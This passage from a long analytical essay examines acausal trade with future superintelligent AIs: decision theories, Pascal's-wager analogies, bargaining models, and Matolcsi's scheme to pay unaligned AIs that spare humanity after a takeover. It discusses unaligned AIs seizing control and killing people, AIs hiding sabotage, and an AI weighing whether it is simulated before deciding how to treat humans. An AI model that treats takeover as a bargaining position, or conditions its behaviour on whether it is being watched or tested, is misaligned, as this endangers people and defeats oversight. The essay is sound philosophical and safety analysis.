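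An AI that starts with EDT might be a partial exception if it rewrites its own rules early enough. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that the rewritten agent would ignore new correlations but keep trying to benefit those with whom the original was correlated at the moment of rewriting, and would even gather evidence about who they were. Ana could gain from this only if the AI rewrote itself before it learned about her donation. If a newspaper had reported the donation, the AI might well have read about it in training, long before it could rewrite its rules. If the donation appeared only in a bank record that the AI had not yet seen, she would still have a chance, provided that the original AI's decision was correlated with hers.

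ECL could lead an AI to treat people well for another reason. Finnveden suggests that an AI might give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone, because distant agents would do something for its values in return. This requires some of those agents to care specifically about the survival of civilizations like ours, and to prefer it to anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. Even then, helpers and non-helpers alike would benefit, so it would give Ana no reason to donate.

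### Whether correlation reaches across values

Even for distant partners, ECL changes what someone should do only if their decisions correlate with those of agents who have different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that these correlations are strong enough. On DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. This doubt applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

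In the example of the million agents, if your correlation with agents who have different values were a tenth, instead of half, of your correlation with the rest, sharing would bring your values about $6.57, while taking the dollar would still bring $21. You could therefore be correlated with a great many agents and still have no reason to change what you do, because most of the effect would be on agents already pursuing your goals.

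Jim Buhler had offered one explanation for such a pattern in an essay written in June 2023 and later published as *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. Buhler argues that two agents' choices are linked only if the agents agree about decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. A match in all these respects is much more likely to come from a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, than from chance, just as animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. A common origin also shapes values, so the agents most closely linked to us will tend to want what we want.

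Buhler also thinks the links are fragile. The same person might respond differently to the same argument depending on their mood or on who presented it. Suppose Alice, having eaten lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against herself as she was before lunch, and another against a random believer in ECL from somewhere in the universe. Her choice is far more likely to match her earlier self's. Buhler concludes that she can't tell which other values her partners hold, and that trying to serve them would probably waste her effort. (Buhler no longer stands by every part of the essay, and thinks an earlier piece by DiGiovanni makes the case better.)

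Defenders of ECL had already addressed similar worries. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred expect reasoning to converge to some extent across civilizations. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents will tend to find it, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Some agents should therefore discover something like ECL. One objection is that agents in different situations have very different options. Nguyen and Aldred reply that many kinds of agent would naturally think of a general commitment to benefit others who do ECL. They acknowledge unpublished work arguing that the differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, and they call the crucial ratio of correlations "highly contested". Nguyen believes it is high enough.

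Finnveden argues more specifically that the case for ECL is much the same whatever your values are, so how you respond to it should be evidence about how others respond, whether or not they share your values. Finnveden also gives the counterargument that your choice may be the best evidence about people who are especially similar to you, and that having the same values may be part of being similar. On balance, Finnveden puts the correlation between humans with different values at 10 per cent or more of the correlation between humans with the same values. That is a cautious figure for members of one species, and if the true value were close to 10 per cent, it would be too low to justify sharing in Nguyen and Aldred's example.

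The defenders give good reasons to expect some correlation across values, but ECL needs the ratio to be large, and nobody has a way to measure it. Buhler's argument suggests looking at AIs trained on human writing, since they would have something of a common origin with people. Such an AI might learn human ways of reasoning from that writing, while later training gave it quite different goals. It could then correlate with people more than an alien would. But if it were the singleton on Earth, it would still know what people had done.

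### Norms instead of bargains

Andrew Critch, whose theorem about programs with limited proofs supports one form of cooperation without simulation, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that deals between pairs of agents are the wrong thing to study. In Critch's view, simulating a trading partner takes a lot of computation, and trading with one partner at a time is inefficient. A civilization would do better to work out what others broadly value and produce that, because many of them would then reward it at the same time. Distant civilizations could also settle on general norms, such as refusing some kinds of deal.

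To agree on a norm, the members of a group need an argument that each can follow without reasoning forever about what the others think. Critch cites Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that every member upholds a certain norm, and let □x mean that x has a proof. Suppose each member upholds the norm if it can prove □x → x, meaning that if x has a proof, then x is true. It follows that □(□x → x) → x. By the lemma, x is then provable, and the proof takes six steps.

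1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, so x → (□x → x).
2. Line 1 has a proof, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. The members' rule gives □(□x → x) → x.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Line 4 now has a proof, so □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 give x, and everyone upholds the norm.

No member has to run another member's program, but the proof applies only to agents that already follow the rule in line 3. It holds for any norm they apply the rule to, good or bad.

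Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something like this by asking what thoughtful beings would agree that thoughtful beings should do. Critch thinks the most likely norms concern respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. Under such a norm, an alien civilization should get our consent before visiting Earth, just as people should get yours before entering your home. Boundaries are good candidates because many kinds of beings have them and would independently notice that they matter. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* had already reached a similar position through ECL, concluding that there is one best compromise morality and that a person's own values should affect their actions only slightly.

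Wei Dai questioned why norms should emerge, since each civilization might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging leaves a civilization vulnerable, because another could exaggerate its preferences to gain a larger share. Civilizations would therefore need norms about boundaries to govern whether and how they merge.

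Dai's other objection is more serious for a helper. If civilizations like ours often lose control of the AIs they build, unaligned AIs may make up most of the society whose norms Critch hopes to infer, which makes it even harder to tell what its members would agree on. Another reader expected the most aggressively expanding agents to dominate because they would control the most resources. Critch does not claim that the norms would protect us, and strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them.

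Respect for boundaries might stop an AI from harming people, but it would not oblige the AI to reward anyone. Ana needs a norm that AIs repay people for help given before the AIs existed. The agents with the most power to uphold such a norm would be AIs already in control of their worlds, and they would only lose by upholding it.

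## Choosing among many possible future AIs, and the terms of the deal

Even if some future AIs would repay help, a person today still has to decide which one to help. Only one AI can become the singleton, and nobody knows which. The helper can only assign probabilities to the candidates, which differ in their goals and in how they make decisions, and some would want opposite things from people today.

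Suppose Lena has $1,000 to give away, and one of three kinds of AI will take control. The first, Fast, would come out of a race between companies and would not exist if the race had been slower, so it rewards people who sped AI up. The second, Slow, would come from a project that needed many more years, so it rewards people who slowed AI down, as Leake expects an aligned AI to do. The third, Null, rewards nobody, perhaps because it follows CDT or because it has concluded that its helpers were only guessing. A reward would be worth $1,000,000 to Lena, and her gift is too small to noticeably affect which AI takes control.

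If p is the chance that the AI she backs takes control, backing it is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 on average, compared with $0 for keeping the money.

| Chance of Fast | Chance of Slow | Chance of Null | Value of speeding AI up | Value of slowing AI down | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 96% | $29,000 | $9,000 | Speed up |
| 1% | 3% | 96% | $9,000 | $29,000 | Slow down |
| 2% | 2% | 96% | $19,000 | $19,000 | Either |
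| 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% | −$500 | −$500 | Keep the money |

When Fast and Slow are equally likely, their rewards give Lena no reason to prefer one direction to the other. They can still give her a reason to back one, even if she chooses by tossing a coin. She should keep her money only if Fast and Slow are each less than 0.1 per cent likely.

The incentives cancel more completely if Slow also rewards people who merely did nothing to speed AI up. Keeping the money can then earn a reward too, so speeding AI up is better only if Fast is over 0.1 percentage points more likely than Slow. If each has a 2 per cent probability, speeding AI up is worth $19,000 and keeping the money is worth $20,000, and the difference is the cost of the gift.

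### Many gods and many muggers

Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is best to live as a Christian as long as there is any chance that God exists, because salvation is infinitely good. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could make the same argument for Islam. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* discusses a third possibility, a god who saves only people who believe in no god. If salvation has infinite value, belief and unbelief both have infinite expected value, however unlikely each god is.

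Duncan thinks this version of the objection proves too much. Imagine two lottery tickets with the same prize, one of which wins 999,999 times in a million and the other once in a million. The first is obviously better, yet if the prize is infinite, both have infinite expected value. So Duncan replaces infinity with a very large finite number, H. Choosing Christianity is then better than unbelief when

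p_c − p_s > f/H,

where p_c is the chance of a god who favours Christians, p_s is the chance of a god who favours sceptics, and f is what the believer gives up in this world. With f at $1,000 and H at $1,000,000, this is Lena's condition in the case where Slow rewards people for doing nothing. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) keeps the infinite rewards but uses a number system in which infinities differ in size, and also concludes that the right bet depends on how probable one thinks each god is. Duncan argues that nobody has good grounds for putting p_c above p_s, so the wager fails.

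The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. An AI with humane values might resemble this god if it disapproved of people who rushed to build it for a reward.

Because a singleton could give far more than $1,000,000, Lena also faces a problem called Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and keeps raising the reward he promises in return. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives an example in which the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep any promise. The mugger asks for $20 and promises $100 quadrillion. The offer is worth $100 on average, so the victim pays. Similarly, if Lena fixes the chance of repayment before she imagines the reward, she can always imagine one large enough to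 justify her gift.

Ignoring tiny chances is a risky way to avoid this problem. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes someone who treats any chance of one in twenty or less as zero. That person would play a game in which a twenty-sided die earns them a penny on nineteen faces and costs them a fortune on the last. Another solution is to assign lower chances to larger promises. If a promise ten times larger is ten times less likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Lena has a separate reason to do this, because an AI that gives up a larger share of its gain needs stronger evidence that her help depended on it. But a reward that is enormous for a person may be a tiny share for a singleton, so this reason has little force until the imagined reward is large even for the singleton.

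*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection. For every remote chance of a great reward for handing over the wallet, there is an equally remote chance of an equal reward for keeping it. The mugger persuades by drawing attention only to the first. Discussion of future AIs can mislead in a similar way. AIs that reward their makers come to mind easily because people have written a good deal about them, but that doesn't make them more probable than AIs with the opposite policy.

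### Where evidence breaks the symmetry

Hiller and Hasan hold that remote possibilities cancel out only when they are symmetrical. Going for a drive slightly raises the risk of climate damage. It might also make the world better by some fluke, but the evidence points towards harm, so the risk still counts.

The comparison with Pascal's gods is weakest here, because people know something about how AI develops. In the forum discussion *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, one participant argued that we know too little about possible AIs to favour any of them. Another replied that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds. Developers build AIs to do useful work, and even an AI that destroyed the world to make paperclips would probably have started as a product. Most possible minds could not do useful work, so some AIs are far more likely to be built than others.

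Hiller and Hasan point out that a mugger with magical powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is itself evidence against the promise. An AI's need for help isn't suspicious in this way, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can do nothing for itself.

Most of this evidence is about which AI people will build, but Lena also needs to know what that AI would reward. Suppose she sees a 60 per cent chance that a hurried race will produce the singleton and a 20 per cent chance that a patient project will. She guesses that an AI from the race would have a 1 per cent chance of rewarding its helpers, and an AI from the patient project a 10 per cent chance. Her chance of a reward is then 0.6 per cent if she speeds AI up and 2 per cent if she slows it down. If she has the two reward rates the wrong way round, the chances are 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent, and she should speed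 AI up instead. News about companies and training methods can improve her estimates of which project will succeed, but it is much less useful for estimating the reward rates.

### Trade among partners who are only inferred

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote a 2017 series of posts, in which the agents are in separate rooms, that works out how such uncertainty affects trade. The simplest case has two agents. Each can advance the other's goals by an amount x, but doing so sets back its own goals by x²/2, so each further bit of help sets them back more than the last.

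If both agents are certain to exist, each gives 1 unit at a cost of 1/2, and so gains 1/2. Now let q be the chance that the other agent exists. Each agent gives until the next bit of help costs as much as the expected return, which happens at x = q. It pays q²/2 and receives q with probability q, so its expected gain is

q × q − q²/2 = q²/2.

At q = 1/10 the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of the gain under certainty. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because the partner is less likely to give anything and also gives less if it does exist. Gains fall similarly in Treutlein's model when value grows with the square root of resources.

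The double decrease disappears in a case Armstrong imagines, where agents strike their deal before any of them exists and weight each other's goals by how likely each agent is to come into existence. Two equally likely agents would then give as much as if both were certain to exist. But once an agent exists, it has to honour a deal that may give it nothing, much as a UDT agent pays after losing the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. Armstrong mostly sets such deals aside, partly because it is unclear why anyone would accept them.

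A large number of potential partners could make up for the double decrease. In the simple model, a thousand partners who each have a one in ten chance of existing are worth as much as ten who certainly exist. Armstrong thinks the number of possible agents might be so high that a lot of trade happens anyway. The gains are larger when agents' goals are compatible. For example, an agent that wants staples and an agent that wants green things can both make green staples with almost no extra resources. Goals that are common or easy to deduce also attract more trade, while agents with directly opposed goals may have little to offer each other except restraint.

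Having many possible partners helps Lena much less, because only one of them can become the singleton. Suppose ten AIs are equally likely to do so, and each would match whatever she gave it. In Armstrong's model, her total gain is 10 × 0.005, or 0.05, which is a tenth of what she would gain from one certain partner. Adding more candidates only splits the same total probability among more AIs. And if some of them want AI sped up and others want it slowed down, helping one may set back another.

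Armstrong concluded that acausal trade involves extreme guesswork and warned that the partners exist only in our heads. People who infer that a partner exists can also infer that it wants whatever they were already inclined to do. Someone who enjoys working on AI may find Fast easy to believe in, and someone who fears AI may feel the same about Slow.

### Splitting the gains

Suppose Lena has settled on Fast. Her help is worth 100 units of resources to Fast, and one unit would make up for her trouble if she were certain to receive it. Any reward between 1 and 100 units would then leave both better off. If she sees only a 3 per cent chance of receiving the reward and values every unit equally, the reward has to be more than 33 units. If the chance is below 1 per cent, no reward suits both sides.

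The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If Lena is certain of payment and values every unit equally, that product is (100 − r)(r − 1), where r is the reward, and it is highest at 50.5 units. But people usually value each extra unit less than the one before. If each doubling of the reward is worth the same to Lena, the product is proportional to (100 − r) × log r, which peaks at about 24 units, a smaller reward because less is enough to satisfy her.

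*Acausal trade naturally results in the Nash bargaining* derives Nash's solution from supply and demand. Let x and y be the gains of the two sides, and let the price P convert the first side's gains into the second's. The post requires that both sides' gains be equal in value at this price, so that Px = y, and that no other feasible deal have a higher total value at the same price. For any alternative gains x′ and y′, it follows that Px′ + y′ ≤ 2y. Dividing by y gives

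x′/x + y′/y ≤ 2.

Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so x′y′ ≤ xy. The original deal therefore has the highest product, as Nash's solution requires.

Each side's gain depends on what it would get without a deal, but the post doesn't say how to determine that. If Fast would have come to exist just as soon without Lena, her help is worth almost nothing to it, and there is hardly anything to split.

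The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one rival to Nash's rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal, which comes to about 28 units for the easily satisfied Lena. If she helps only AIs that would give at least 28 units, and Fast would give 24, she doesn't help and both lose a deal that would have benefited them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this miscoordination, in which each side plays its part in a different efficient deal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that a clash between these two rules can prevent cooperation even when both sides know all the payoffs.

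*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players separately choose B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who wants the largest total chooses B, while one who cares most about the worse-off player chooses S. Nash's rule recommends tossing a coin to decide between B and S, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. But both players have to use the same coin and agree on what heads means, which is hard for a person and an AI that cannot talk to each other.

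When Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately to follow different rules of this kind, the agents often failed to cooperate. Agents that could switch between several rules did better. But an agent that accepts many ideas of fairness is easier to exploit, and the researchers found no way to remove this trade-off completely. Armstrong makes a similar point about trading networks, where agents with the broadest ideas of fairness find the most partners but probably profit less from each.

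*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests a compromise. An agent can accept less than it thinks fair, as long as the other side also gets less than it would have from the fair deal. Lena could apply this by helping, with a probability of 94 per cent, an AI that gives only 24 units. Fast would then gain an average of 0.94 × 76, or about 71.4 units, slightly less than the 72 it would keep by giving 28. It would therefore have no reason to insist on its own rule, and the deal would still go ahead most of the time. But Lena would have to know how much Fast had chosen to give.

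Agreeing on terms is only one of several obstacles. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers deals with AIs that already exist, such as promising an AI future resources if it reveals past sabotage. It argues that each side's gains and the credibility of the promises roughly multiply together, so a deal can fail if just one of these is very low. Credibility is much lower in Lena's case because she cannot even receive a promise.

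### What a helper has to sell

A singleton has little use for anything a person could give it, but Lena acts before it exists. If her work raised the chance of Fast taking control by one in a billion, and Fast valued resources in proportion to their amount, her help would be worth a billionth of everything it would ever control. That could easily be enough to provide anything she might want, so even a small contribution can be worth having for Fast.

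Competition between helpers could still push the reward down. Suppose Fast needs one more engineer, and ten equally good engineers would each do the job for slightly over 1 unit. A deal that gives one of them 24 units isn't stable, because Fast and any of the other nine could both do better by agreeing on a smaller reward. Fast doesn't need to hold an auction if the engineers can foresee that its policy is to give slightly over 1 unit. AI companies also pay people wages to do much of this work today, and an AI gains nothing by adding a reward for someone whose salary was already enough to get them to do it.

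Competition between the possible AIs has the opposite effect. If Slow is three times as likely as Fast to take control and repay, Fast has to offer a reward worth more than three times as much to win Lena over. Duncan discusses a similar worry that rival religious sects might outbid one another forever by promising an ever better heaven. Fast and Slow, by contrast, would have to stop raising their offers once the reward used up as much as Lena's help was worth to them. But neither can announce an offer while Lena is deciding, so she has to imagine what each would bid against the other.

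## Pledging payment to an AI that spares humanity

The versions of the bargain described so far require people today to judge an AI that nobody has built. The most developed version leaves that task to their descendants. People resolve now that, if humanity ends up in control of the future, it will pay the unaligned AIs that would have spared humans if they had taken control. By then humanity would have its own superintelligence, and could simulate an unaligned AI to find out what it does. In this version, the AI leaves everybody a planet to live on instead of rewarding its helpers.

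### From Dr. Evil to rogue AIs

An early version of the idea has a supervillain in place of the AI. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has put a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, where it has exactly the same experiences as he does, including reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and torture it otherwise. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think himself exactly as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender if his plans aren't worth that risk of torture.

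This follows from a principle of indifference, which says that if you know your world contains several individuals whose experiences you couldn't tell apart from your own, you should think yourself equally likely to be each of them. Elga supports it with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. On heads they wake only Al, and on tails only the duplicate. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still put heads at 10 per cent. That is consistent only if he would have thought himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate had both woken. But someone who would have been 90 per cent sure of being Al in that case can consistently put heads at 50 per cent, and has no independent reason to accept Elga's verdict about the coin. Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil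 With Indifference?* (2005) rejects the principle and objects that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, by treating unknown odds as if they were known to be even.

Elga applies the principle only to individuals in the same world. He says extending it to different possible worlds would be absurd, because everyone would then have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. This limit matters for an AI that appears to have just taken over. Either it really won, or humans won and are simulating it, and these are two different histories. Unless both are real, the AI has to judge how likely each history was and can't simply count copies of itself.

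Rolf Nelson applied similar reasoning to AI in 2007, on a mailing list about superintelligence and on a blog. In one post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion about Dr. Evil, and guessed that Elga would not really surrender. Nelson thought that any human would dismiss such an argument, but an AI might not.

In one of Nelson's examples, Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would build an AI that cares only about its own reward, and nobody can tell in advance which of them is the better programmer. They agree to toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build the AI that Bob would have built and give it the same observations it would have had if Bob had won. Her AI will then cut off the reward of Bob's AI unless Bob's AI leaves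 people reasonable freedom. Bob's AI therefore can't tell who won the toss. Leaving people free would reduce its reward by a thousandth. Refusing would bring the full reward if Bob won and nothing if Alice did. So it leaves people free as long as it thinks the chance that Alice won is more than one in a thousand.

Nelson listed several ways this could fail. The AI might destroy humanity before it considered simulations. Its makers might build in the assumption that its world is real, or it might have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation. Nelson thought the plan unlikely to succeed but possibly worth attempting, and proposed an "Open Promise", under which people would ask a superintelligence, after it arrives, which promise they should have made beforehand, and then keep that promise if it took no more than a hundred-thousandth of their resources.

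Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture". An AI is captured if it restrains itself because it thinks it may be in a simulation and cares how the simulators will respond. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly, arguing that it is probably in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, whose makers are testing its benevolence. It calls one part of this argument "Rolf Nelson's attack".

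### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi turned these suggestions into a detailed scheme in September 2024.

1. Humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over. If no computer simulation can do that, humanity can let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.
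3. When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. To earn payment, it has to prevent other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It also has to rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

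The AI has to rewrite its code before it can check whether its world is real, because an AI that had confirmed it was in base reality, the world that is not a simulation, would gain nothing by sparing anyone.

Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would pay only two planets if it left just a few people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept copies of their minds running on a computer. He would add up to ten more planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind and that he would approve of. The AI only has to predict what simulators with such views would reward, not work out what is best for humanity. Matolcsi compares this to predicting, during training, which answers people will rate highly.

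Humanity has to give up more than one planet in worlds where it wins for Earth to survive in worlds where it loses to AI. To a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, that is a bad deal. Matolcsi would accept it because he doesn't want AI to kill his friends and their children. Since the AI would spare everyone, including those who opposed it, the scheme gives nobody a reason to help an unaligned AI take over.

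### When sparing humans pays

Suppose the AI values planets linearly, so that ten are worth ten times as much to it as one. Let p be the chance that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares the humans, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and gives up one if it is in base reality. Sparing them is therefore better when

10p − (1 − p) > 0.

This simplifies to 11p > 1, so p has to exceed 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. If the payment is R planets instead of ten, p has to exceed 1/(R + 1).

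The value of p depends on how often humanity wins and how many simulations it then runs. Let w be the chance that a civilization like ours keeps control, and N the number of simulated takeovers that each successful civilization runs. If the AI gives equal weight to each situation it can't tell apart from its own, then

p = wN/(wN + 1 − w).

Putting this into the condition for a payment of R planets gives

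w × N × R > 1 − w.

| Chance that humanity wins | Simulations per victory | Planets per simulation | Chance that the AI is in a simulation | Average gain from sparing humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 50% | +4.50 planets |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1% | −0.89 planets |
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | +9.01 planets |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 50.3% | +4.53 planets |

When humanity has only a 1 per cent chance of winning, one simulation that rewards the AI with ten planets isn't enough. Humanity can make up for this by offering a bigger reward or running more simulations. Either way, it gives up 1,000 planets each time it wins, and the AI does better by sparing people.

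### Whether the simulations add anything

Only the total payment, N × R, matters to this AI. A million simulations with a payment of ten planets each give the AI the same reason to spare people as one simulation with a payment of ten million. An accurate prediction of the AI's behaviour could even replace the simulation. For this reason Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the millions of simulations mostly a distraction. In his view, the core of Matolcsi's essay is a trade between the worlds where humanity wins and the worlds where it loses.

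Matolcsi accepts this for ideal agents but doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) sees no causal link between sparing humans in its own world and receiving a payment in another, so it has no reason to trade across worlds. If it may be in a simulation, though, sparing the humans around it may directly cause the simulators to pay it. It only needs to accept that its world may not be real, not that its choice is linked to events it can't affect. Running many simulations could also help with an AI that, like many people, gives more weight to what is probable than to expected totals. Matolcsi thinks the simulations would take few resources compared with the payments. He also thinks there is about an even chance that humanity would need some kind of simulation anyway, to find out which AIs would spare people.

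Soares, the main critic of trade with a future AI, doesn't think the number of simulations should influence a sensible AI at all. An AI that cares about the outside world has no reason to care how many of its copies are in simulations. An AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies could see the simulations as a threat and ignore them, Soares argues, because it would have been better off if nobody had made the offer. If the scheme works only on AIs that are foolish in a particular way, people would have to make sure they built that kind. Matolcsi replies that he threatens nobody. Simulated AIs that cooperate receive planets, and he wants even those that refuse to end up glad to exist.

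Greenblatt, who supports much of the scheme, sees a different problem with relying on foolish AIs. If the number of simulations can sway an AI, anyone with enough computers can sway it, and humanity would have to compete with all of them. This probably defeats the essay's more ambitious offer, which Matolcsi designed for AIs that want only to survive or to finish a limited task. The offer promises certain survival to an AI that hands the world to an aligned successor, a 50 per cent chance to one that merely spares people, and at most 25 per cent to one that harms them needlessly. Matolcsi conceded that other simulators could make similar offers.

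An AI might also refuse to take the idea seriously. Matolcsi imagines one that won't give up a real planet for simulators it has never seen. He guesses that an AI with this attitude would struggle to take over the world, but admits that plenty of shrewd people share the attitude. One reader thought the scheme assumes that an AI would be confused about simulations in the same way people are.

### An AI that runs simulations of its own

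The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI could use the same method against humanity. After taking over, it could simulate its own younger self many times, without rewarding any copy for sparing humanity. Suppose humanity had a one in a thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it won. Humans would then run an average of a thousand simulations for each world in which the two sides compete. If the AI runs 100,000 of its own, the chance that a young AI is in a simulation run by humans falls to about 1 per cent.

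That is well below 1/11, but an AI that values planets linearly should still spare people. Simulations where nobody pays don't affect the calculation, because sparing the humans in them gains the AI nothing and loses it no real planet. The AI still has to weigh a thousand human simulations, each paying ten planets, against the loss of one planet in base reality.

To change this result, the AI would have to reward the copies that refused to spare people. Matolcsi argues that the AI would give up resources mainly through these rewards, and that humanity could offer more. Some people would give up many planets to save Earth, whereas an AI with linear values wouldn't give up more than one planet to keep one. An AI that wants only paperclips couldn't make the reward attractive to its copies, because it would turn the planets into paperclips whether or not it gave them to a copy. An AI that wants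 to survive could do better by promising a long life to every simulated copy of itself. Matolcsi doesn't know how to assess that strategy.

Bushnaq doubted that such an arms race would happen. He expected the outcome to depend only on each side's chance of winning and on how much humanity would offer. If humanity's chance was small, its share of the gains would be about as small, however many simulations anyone ran. That share might keep Earth safe for a billion years or for only one year.

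### What the winners could afford

Greenblatt answers that even a tiny share is enough, because the AI gives up so little by sparing humanity. A planet is a negligible part of the universe. The AI may lose more through delay, since it might spread fastest by turning the whole Earth into a factory for space probes. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures Matolcsi uses, about one five-billionth of the reachable universe moves permanently out of reach each year. Aliens expanding towards us could add to the loss, but Matolcsi puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe.

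Greenblatt imagines an AI that gives up less than a hundred-millionth of its own universe and expects a millionth of another in return. As a cautious estimate, he supposes that naturally evolved species, including humans, end up with 1 per cent of everything and use a millionth of that to rescue others. That amounts to a hundred-millionth of the whole, just enough to cover Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay.

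Soares doubts that the winners would have enough to pay, because they may be extremely rare. His argument assumes that history keeps splitting into branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Branches differ in weight, and a payment from a branch with little weight counts for little. If humanity wins only in branches with a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², the winners could hand over their entire universe and buy the losers just one star. A weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ is that of an outcome that needs 75 fair quantum coin tosses to all land the right way. The table shows how much of its universe each winning branch would have to spend to pay for all the losing ones.

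| Weight of the winning branches | Cost of one star per losing branch | Cost of a year's delay per losing branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 100 universes |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | The whole universe | About 400 trillion universes |

The figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ is not Soares's estimate of the chance that humanity survives. Someone might put that chance at 50 per cent only because they don't know how hard it is to align an AI. But if alignment is very hard, almost every branch starting from today could end in failure.

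People in branches that split from ours very recently would be the most eager to rescue us, since they would remember us and be nearly the same people. But if we are doomed, almost all of them are doomed too. Branches that split off long ago include more winners, but those winners would have far more lost civilizations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Matolcsi replies that going further back adds winners as well as losers, so only the ratio between them matters. He would include in that ratio any civilization similar enough to ours that his essay is evidence of what its people would do.

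Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argued that survival can't be as unlikely as 2⁻⁷⁵, even in branches that split off within living memory. Suppose that Soares's own work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. Tiny quantum events decided whether he or a sibling was born, so a single such event can change the risk by about that much, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi said that if Soares really thought nothing like this could make a difference, he would do more good by buying malaria nets. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they started fifty years ago, because they could change who was born. He guessed that they wouldn't be enough if Earth is doomed and they started only today. But even if one branch in ten billion survives, the survivors could give up a star for every losing branch, though not enough to make up for a year's delay.

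To widen the pool of rescuers, Greenblatt suggested a kind of insurance among alien civilizations. None of them would know in advance whether it was competent enough to align an AI, so all would agree that those who succeeded would rescue those who failed. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to join other people's cancer insurance. The others can see the tumour, so the smoker has to rely on charity. Greenblatt answered, using the reasoning of updateless decision theory (UDT), that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before starting to smoke. Both thought that if aliens saved us, they would more probably do so out of kindness than because of such a contract, though Greenblatt put the chance that the insurance would matter at about 35 per cent.

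### Telling a real world from a simulated one

The winners would have to guess what the lost worlds were like to simulate them, and Soares argued that nearly all their guesses would be wrong. He compared the task to describing a gas that has spread from one corner of a box to fill it. Inventing a plausible arrangement of the particles is easy, but almost no invented arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If the winners had 2ᴺ plausible histories to choose from, and only a few had really happened, about one simulation in 2ᴺ would match any given losing AI's history, so that AI could be almost certain that its world was real.

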